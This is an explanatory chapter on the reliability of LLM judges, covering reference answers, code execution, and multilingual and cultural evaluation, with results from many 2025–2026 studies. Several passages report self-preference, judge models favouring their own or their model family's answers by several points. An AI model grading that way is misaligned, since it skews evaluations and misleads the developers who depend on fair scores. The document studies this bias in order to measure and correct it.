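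Even the right documents may improve a model's answers only slightly. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models write legal opinions on 81 German exam cases, with and without automatically retrieved statutes. The best search method found only 24% of the legal provisions cited in the reference solutions, even when it could return 50 passages. No search method raised a model's essay score by more than 4.1 points out of 100. Supplying the provisions that the reference solutions cited raised scores by only 2 to 6 points.

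This experiment gave the statutes to the writer of the essay, so it does not measure how much they would help a judge. But a judge with only the statutes would also have to work out which ones apply and what follows from them, while a reference solution already includes that analysis. The reference solutions in this set average 7,080 words, compared with 924 for the facts of the case.

### Running code

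The judge can get evidence about a program or a calculation by running code. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which a judge had to tell correct Python programs from incorrect ones. Its agreement with the known verdicts was below 42% without a tool for running code and about 72% with one.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to choose when to write and run code. Without a reference answer, these judges beat judges that reasoned only in words by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing two, across seven benchmarks.

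In training, Xu and colleagues also tried to discourage the judge from running code unnecessarily. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, a correct verdict earned only a tenth of the usual reward if the judge had run any code, since a program cannot establish whether advice is kind or a legal argument is persuasive.

Running a program shows what it does, but judging it also requires knowing what it should do. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year and writes a program that follows this rule. If it tests the program on 2023 and 2024, both results will be right. If it tests 1900, which was not a leap year, the program will report a leap year and the test will pass, because the model's expected answer contains the same error. The error comes from the model's knowledge of the calendar, so any tests the model writes may contain it too. A test written by someone who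 knows the correct rule would expose it.

### What remains for the person who writes the reference

When a judge relies on a reference, errors in the reference carry over into the score. MT-Bench, an older test of chat models, included model-written references for some questions, and many of these were wrong. In the experiment with business and finance questions, references with deliberate errors led judges to reject many correct answers. References unrelated to the question did not have this effect, so a nearly correct reference can do more harm than an obviously useless one.

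A judge can sometimes catch such an error. In one case, the reference confused two American financial products, annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and correctly passed an answer that contradicted the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* would have counted this as a failure. Whether a judge should overrule the reference depends on which is more likely to be right, and the developer usually cannot know this for each question. A template could instead require the judge to report the conflict so that a person can settle it.

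Omissions in a reference answer can lead a judge to fail good answers or pass bad ones. The fire agency's replies were often brief, and when GPT-4o's answer was more specific than the official reply, the judge tended to mark it wrong. If the reference for the nurse's question names the current drug but not the dose, a judge without medical knowledge may pass an answer with the right drug and a dangerous dose. The person writing the reference has to foresee which details matter, including those needed to catch mistakes that no model has made yet.

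References also need a date because they can become outdated. Chae, Yeom and colleagues used a collection of laws fixed at 30 April 2025, and any later amendment could make an official answer wrong while the template stays the same.

Experts do not always agree on what the reference should contain. In PRBench, a second professional reviewed and edited each task, and an independent expert then checked whether the criteria were valid. The experts agreed on 93.9% of them. Marking whole essays is less consistent. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many examiners marked the same German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. If a single expert writes the reference, every answer may therefore be judged against only one defensible opinion.

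Some checks are easy to automate. Zubaer and colleagues submitted the reference solutions themselves for grading, and these scored 100 out of 100, while solutions to the wrong case scored 0. Such tests can reveal a judge that ignores the reference or a template that fills the wrong slot, but not a mistake in the reference, because a wrong reference also matches itself perfectly. Finding that mistake takes a person who knows the subject, or a source that the reference's writer did not use.

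## How language and local context limit the score

A reference answer can give the judge the facts, but the judge still has to understand the language of the answer and know what counts as a good answer in the region it addresses. "Language context" can mean competence in that language or knowledge of the region and its culture. It can also mean the language of the template, since developers often write grading instructions in English even when the answers are in another language.

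Each of these can fail alone in the hypothetical case of the nurse's question in Swahili. Even with the current guideline in the template, a judge that lacks competence in Swahili may accept the clinical term that the model translated word for word, because it closely matches the English one.

A judge with perfect Swahili but no local knowledge might pass an answer that names a drug from a neighbouring Swahili-speaking country's guideline rather than the local one. A judge with good Swahili and good local knowledge might still give the same answer 3 out of 5 when the criteria are in English and 4 when the developer translates them into Swahili, a difference that must come from the template.

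### The same right answer in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Five models judged the answers that came with five datasets of parallel texts, which together covered 25 languages. All of these answers were correct, so a perfect judge would have passed every one. The template was in English, with a slot for the name of the answer's language.

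Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the plain average of their published results is 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These numbers are hard to interpret because a good judge in this test marks nearly every answer "correct", which makes chance agreement very high. The table shows some of the yes-or-no results. The last column, derived from the other two, shows how often a judge gave the same verdict on an answer in two languages.

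| Judge and task | Right answers passed | Kappa across languages | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o's kappa for summaries was the highest in the study, but its verdicts differed between two languages about one time in five. GPT-3.5 had a much lower kappa on reading questions but rarely changed its verdict. The maths result is the most worrying of the four because GPT-4o gave conflicting verdicts about 20% of the time, even though a correct solution is correct in any language.

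Verdicts in Spanish and German matched those in English relatively well. The match was weaker for low-resource languages such as Telugu, which have little text or labelled data for training models.

Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency. Aya-Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, had an average kappa of 0.27 for yes-or-no verdicts, about the same as Qwen 2.5 and below GPT-4o's 0.34. But comparing different models can't isolate the effect of training, and all five models are now old.

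### Errors that a native speaker would notice

A judge can write a language fluently and still miss errors in it. *M-GATE* tested this with 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them ungrammatical. One sample sentence, in Finnish, says "we were supposed to go to Thailand" but has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand (*Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*). Three of the five models that the researchers used to select sentences misjudged it.

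The best of more than 50 models reached a correlation of only 0.36 between its verdicts and the truth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It got roughly two out of three verdicts right. Linguists wrote the test sentences to trick models and the researchers kept the hardest, so models would fail less often on ordinary text. The models also tended to accept bad sentences more than they rejected good ones, and a model that misses language errors in its own output will score it too high.

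A judge can also miss differences in tone. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge decided whether English and Swahili answers meant the same thing, and agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time. In one disagreement, an English answer described people as "still learning", while the Swahili one said "ni utoto tu" (it is just childishness). The judge classed the two as similar, but the native speaker heard the Swahili as harsher. High agreement can therefore hide errors in the cases where wording matters most.

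Early evidence suggested that LLM judges score too high in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 studies, describes a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues of GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed about an answer, most of all in lower-resource languages and those that do not use the Latin alphabet.

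A model's bias can also lower its scores. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 and native speakers scored 100 samples of tutoring in ten African languages, and the native speakers gave higher scores on most criteria. The two sets of scores were closest on coherence and naturalness. A developer therefore can't correct for a model's weak grasp of a language by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

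Small judge models can do much worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept its verdict only 48% of the time when the order of two Swahili answers was swapped, about the rate expected by chance. Its 66% accuracy in Swahili alone would not have shown this inconsistency.

### Agreement with people in seven languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve judges with people in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers. For each pair, a native or near-native speaker chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice.

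Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often, on 68.8% of verdicts. It was the only judge to beat the 66.0% scored by a rule that always gives the most common human verdict for each language and criterion. Much of the disagreement arose because judges chose ties far less often than people did. On safety in Yoruba, three judges agreed with people only 6% of the time, because they nearly always picked a winner where people saw no difference.

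Judges agreed with people most in Hindi, even more than in English. This may reflect how rarely the Hindi annotators called ties rather than how well the judges knew Hindi, since judges that avoid ties will tend to agree with annotators who also avoid them. The Hindi annotators called the overall quality of two answers a tie in only 2.0% of comparisons, while the Urdu annotators did so in 33.5%. On naturalness, ties ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. Mikhailov and colleagues say that the differences between languages cannot be attributed to language alone, since the sets of questions and the models that wrote the answers also differed.

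The judges also made some of the same errors. The five best judges agreed with one another more (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28), and in 8.9% of verdicts all five chose the option that the human annotator had rejected. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Only one person labelled each pair, though a colleague reviewed the labels, so some of these apparent errors may be matters of taste.

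*PRIMEAPE* also measured self-preference, defined to include a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. It compares how often a judge favours such answers with how often people and unrelated judges do. Nine of twelve combinations of judge and author showed a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, and weakest for safety.

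Mikhailov and colleagues combined all seven languages in these figures, so the figures do not show whether self-preference is stronger in Yoruba than in English. It could plausibly be stronger, because a judge with a poor command of Yoruba has less evidence of quality, which leaves more room for a preference for familiar text. But such a judge may also be worse at telling its own Yoruba from another model's, which could make self-preference weaker.

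### Moving a comparison into Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, changed the language of a comparison and tried to keep everything else the same. The test used 419 items, each with an instruction and two answers, one of which follows the instruction better by an objective standard. Yin prompted GPT-4.1 Mini to translate every item into Chinese and into the mixture of Chinese and English common in technical work, and to preserve every error.

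Four judges then compared the answers in both orders. The table shows their accuracy, with a tie counting as half right, and how often their verdict differed from the one they gave on the English version.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | In Chinese | In mixed text | Changed in Chinese | Changed in mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
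| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

Yin's figures imply that when GPT-4.1 Mini judged the Chinese versions, about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by six points, although about 14% of the verdicts changed.

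Some of these changes have causes other than language. Yin did not report how often verdicts would change if the judges saw the English version again, and Yagubyan's older judges sometimes changed theirs even at temperature 0. Random changes would not explain why all four judges were less accurate in Chinese and mixed text, but flawed translations might. Yin used a program to flag obvious translation problems, such as missing numbers. Without the 19 flagged items, verdicts still changed in 9.1% to 13.8% of cases, but no bilingual person checked whether a translation had improved the worse answer.

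Mixed text also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed an average of 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. Swahili answers that switch into English, like those that Kenya's AI safety institute reported, might have a similar effect, although Yin tested no languages besides English and Chinese.

### Whether judges prefer English

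A preference for English text does not seem to explain the judges' lower accuracy outside English. Yin paired the better English answer with its own Chinese translation, so the right verdict was a tie. The four judges called a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of cases, and when they picked a winner, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the Chinese version in 15.0% of all cases and the English version in 2.6%.

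Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found strong preferences for English with a different design. They took 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, and showed seven judges a right answer and a wrong one, with one of the two in English and the other in another language. The judge had to reply with 1 or 2 and could not call a tie. The measure was:

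preference for English = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language

Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English, but they split when it was in another language. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained as a multilingual judge, favoured answers in the language of the question almost as consistently. For other judges, the preference depended on the language.

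The two designs can give opposite results for the same judge. Suppose a judge can identify the right answer to 70% of the questions and picks the English answer for the rest. In Zhou and colleagues' test, its accuracy is 100% when the right answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili, a preference of 30 points. In Yin's test, the same judge can detect that the two answers are equivalent and call a tie every time. A test with equivalent answers and ties can therefore miss a preference that a forced choice reveals, if the preference matters only when the judge can't identify the right answer.

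The studies also used different languages and models. Yin used only Chinese, which has a lot of training text, while Zhou and colleagues included Swahili and Yoruba. In those two languages, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than chance even when both answers were in the same language. Many of the judges in Zhou's study were also older or smaller models.

Familiarity, measured by perplexity, explains only part of the preference. Judges in Zhou and colleagues' test were somewhat more likely to choose the more familiar answer, but the answer's language had a further effect, which was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. A model that drafts an answer in both English and Swahili and then chooses between the drafts could discard the right one because of its language.

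### The language of the template

The evidence mostly favours giving grading instructions in English, even when the answer is in another language. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained small judges to score answers in English, Spanish and Basque, a low-resource language unrelated to the other two. They compared translating everything, including the rubric, with translating only the question and answer. Judges matched the intended scores better with English rubrics, and keeping the rubric in English during training also helped.

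*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) tested whether the language of the judge's instructions was making its scores unstable across related languages. A native speaker translated the instructions into Estonian, and the judge gave a set of Estonian dialogues nearly the same scores as with the English instructions. This ruled out the language of the instructions as the cause.

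English instructions also have a practical advantage. *M-GATE* found that when the instructions were in the language under test, models more often replied in a form that the software could not read.

Other changes to the template can still have different effects in different languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested common techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving the judge a role. A technique that helped one judge could harm another. Verdicts were also less stable in low-resource languages, though the averages did not show this. A developer who has tuned a template's wording on English answers therefore has to test it again in the target language.

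### Knowing the place as well as the language

A test on Igbo, a language with roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria, shows most clearly that language competence and cultural knowledge can differ. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used sources from Igbo communities to write 296 questions about topics such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One question asks what it means for a family when a kola nut breaks into exactly five parts.

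Eight models wrote short explanations for 59 of the questions, in English and in Igbo. A linguist who speaks Igbo natively scored them from 0 to 2 on each of four qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same explanations, except its own. Its scores agreed very well with the linguist's on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. On cultural accuracy, kappa was below 0.12, and Gemini's scores were far too high.

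The judge regularly gave higher marks to explanations that the linguist scored 0 for cultural accuracy, so the low kappa can't be due only to the linguist giving most explanations the same score, though that can lower kappa too. There was only one human rater, and another Igbo speaker might have been less strict. The models are also no longer current.

The likely cause is that the model lacks the same knowledge when it scores as when it writes, which is also why it misses factual errors in other subjects. Gemini's explanations were the best of the eight models', yet the linguist rated only 26.0% of them fully accurate. When the same questions were multiple-choice, Gemini picked the right option 97.2% of the time. Uzor and colleagues argue that the models matched patterns in the options without understanding the culture. The difference is also consistent with the finding that models can recognise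 facts they cannot produce, but if Gemini has that ability, it did not help Gemini judge free text.

For most of the models, cultural accuracy was about as poor in English as in Igbo, so language did not explain the missing knowledge. Uzor and colleagues also told models to answer the multiple-choice questions in a local role, such as a professor or a married woman from one of two Igbo states. The roles helped some models and harmed others, and changing the state moved accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

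According to the 2026 review, Watts and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed less with people when an answer involved culturally specific detail, and that agreement on scores for single answers was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business.

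A judge can label cultural content consistently and still disagree with people from that culture. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories from five African communities. Between runs, it assigned the same categories 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. Against human annotations, its F1 for finding exactly the same passages was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa, rising to only 0.20 and 0.17 when partial matches counted. The human annotators also agreed with one another much less than the judge's runs did, so part of the mismatch reflects differences of opinion about culture.

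Using several judges doesn't settle questions of cultural sensitivity. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between judges was particularly weak on this criterion but fairly strong on visible features, such as whether an answer refused the request.

### How multilingual studies check their judges

The 2026 review searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned model judges, only 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. In 23 of these, researchers compared the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts or with known correct labels in at least one language. In eight others, they did not check the judge directly, and in the remaining two they checked only whether its verdicts were consistent.

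Even the 23 offer limited reassurance, because the check often covered only English. One study built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only on English dialogues. Checks are easiest to arrange in English, and judges are least likely to fail in it. The review does not count how many of the 23 checked only English, though it concludes that most validation is still limited to English.

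Three of the eight studies without a check judged text in low-resource languages. One of them used GPT-4o as the sole judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities. Another treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, as correct labels. The review covers papers available by November 2025, so practice may have improved since.

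The review also points out that the judge and the author are more likely to be the same model when few models handle a language well. A developer who needs a judge for English can choose among dozens of capable models from many companies. For Igbo there may be one or two, and the developer will probably want the best one to write the answers as well, so a model can end up scoring its own output without anyone intending it.

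This also makes self-preference harder to measure, because unrelated judges that barely know the language can't reliably score the answer. If the only competent judge gives its own answer a 5 and the others give it a 3, the first may be biased toward its own work or the others may have misread the text. Uzor and colleagues avoided self-evaluation by leaving out Gemini's answers, so the strongest model's work received no machine score.

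### Checks by people who speak the language

The most direct remedy is to have speakers of the language grade a sample of the answers that the judge has scored. The sample need not be large. If speakers check 100 answers that the judge passed and reject 10, the share of bad answers among all those it passed is probably between 6% and 17%.

It need not be very expensive either. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* earned $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair on average, including the time to write reasons for five verdicts. At that rate, two people could each grade 100 pairs for about $1,000 in total. Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them, especially for a small language and a specialised subject.

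The grader needs subject and local knowledge as well as the language. For the nurse's question, the grader should be a clinician who works in the country, since another Swahili speaker might notice the strange term but miss the outdated drug. Separate marks for language, facts and local fit are also worth the extra effort. In the Igbo test, the judge succeeded on language but failed on culture, and a single combined score could have hidden that failure.

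People also disagree with each other, as the two Hausa speakers who graded clinical answers did. At least two people should therefore grade each answer, so that the developer can see whether the judge disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other.

Reading the judge's explanations is a poor substitute for such a check. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read the explanations, without the answers, for verdicts that contradicted the human choice. The readers inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of these explanations and the human choice from only 2%. A developer who can't read Urdu would find these explanations clear and have no reason to doubt them.

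### Translating before judging

Another remedy is to have judges compare only English texts, so they never have to read the other language. In the translation part of *M-GATE*, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate conversation, back into English. Three judges compare the result with the original.

On 300 such translations, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three professional annotators. The judges also showed very little self-preference, scoring translations by their own company's models about 0.03 points higher than expected on a five-point scale. Comparing two English sentences with a stated meaning leaves much less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two free answers.

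But the method can hide the errors that matter in the Swahili case. A clinical term that the model translated word for word from English will probably turn back into the correct English term, so the judge gets a perfect match even though no local clinician would use the Swahili phrase. A translator can also repair bad grammar or soften a harsh word such as *utoto*. Translation quality also depends heavily on how much text a language has on the web (a correlation of 0.86 in *M-GATE*), so the method is weakest for the languages where judges most need help.

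Translating an answer into English is more promising for checking facts. A judge trained on English sources that contain the current guideline may detect the wrong drug more easily in an English translation. Yin's results seem to support this, since all four judges were most accurate in English. But the English text in that study was the original, so the results don't show what happens when a model first translates a Swahili or Chinese answer into English. Translation also can't supply cultural knowledge that the judge lacks in English, as the Igbo results show.

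### Judges trained for a language

Developers can also train a judge for the language. The table shows the average correlation between small judges' scores and the intended scores in Zubiaga and colleagues' main test.

| Training as a judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Examples in the tested language | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Examples in all three languages | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

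Training on examples in all three languages gave the best results in Basque and Spanish but somewhat worse results in English. Fu and Liu found that multilingual training doesn't help, but that finding concerns Aya-Expanse, which had general training in many languages. Zubiaga and colleagues trained their judges specifically to grade, using translated examples, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

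Starting with a model that already knows the language helped too. Latxa, a version of Llama with extra training in Basque, reached 0.75 in Basque without training as a judge. The averages in the table imply that the other two small models reached about 0.48. With that training, Latxa reached 0.81.

These gains apply to answers that resemble the training examples. In the main test, GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, and the training examples were made in a similar way. On a different set of answers, scored by humans, the same training made larger models worse, and large models without this training did better than small models that had it. For a low-resource language, a developer may have no suitable examples to train on.

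Training in a language doesn't guarantee knowledge of its speakers' culture, either. AfriqueQwen, one of the eight models in the Igbo test, was built for African languages. Its explanations scored close to the maximum for language quality, but its cultural accuracy was about as low as that of general models.

For the Swahili case, a cheaper option is to put the missing local knowledge into the template. Along with the current national guideline, the developer could add a short glossary of the clinical terms that nurses in the country use. The judge could then check for both faults by comparing the answer with these texts. A clinician from the country would have to write or check the glossary, because a model that invents a clinical term in its answer may well put the same term in the glossary.
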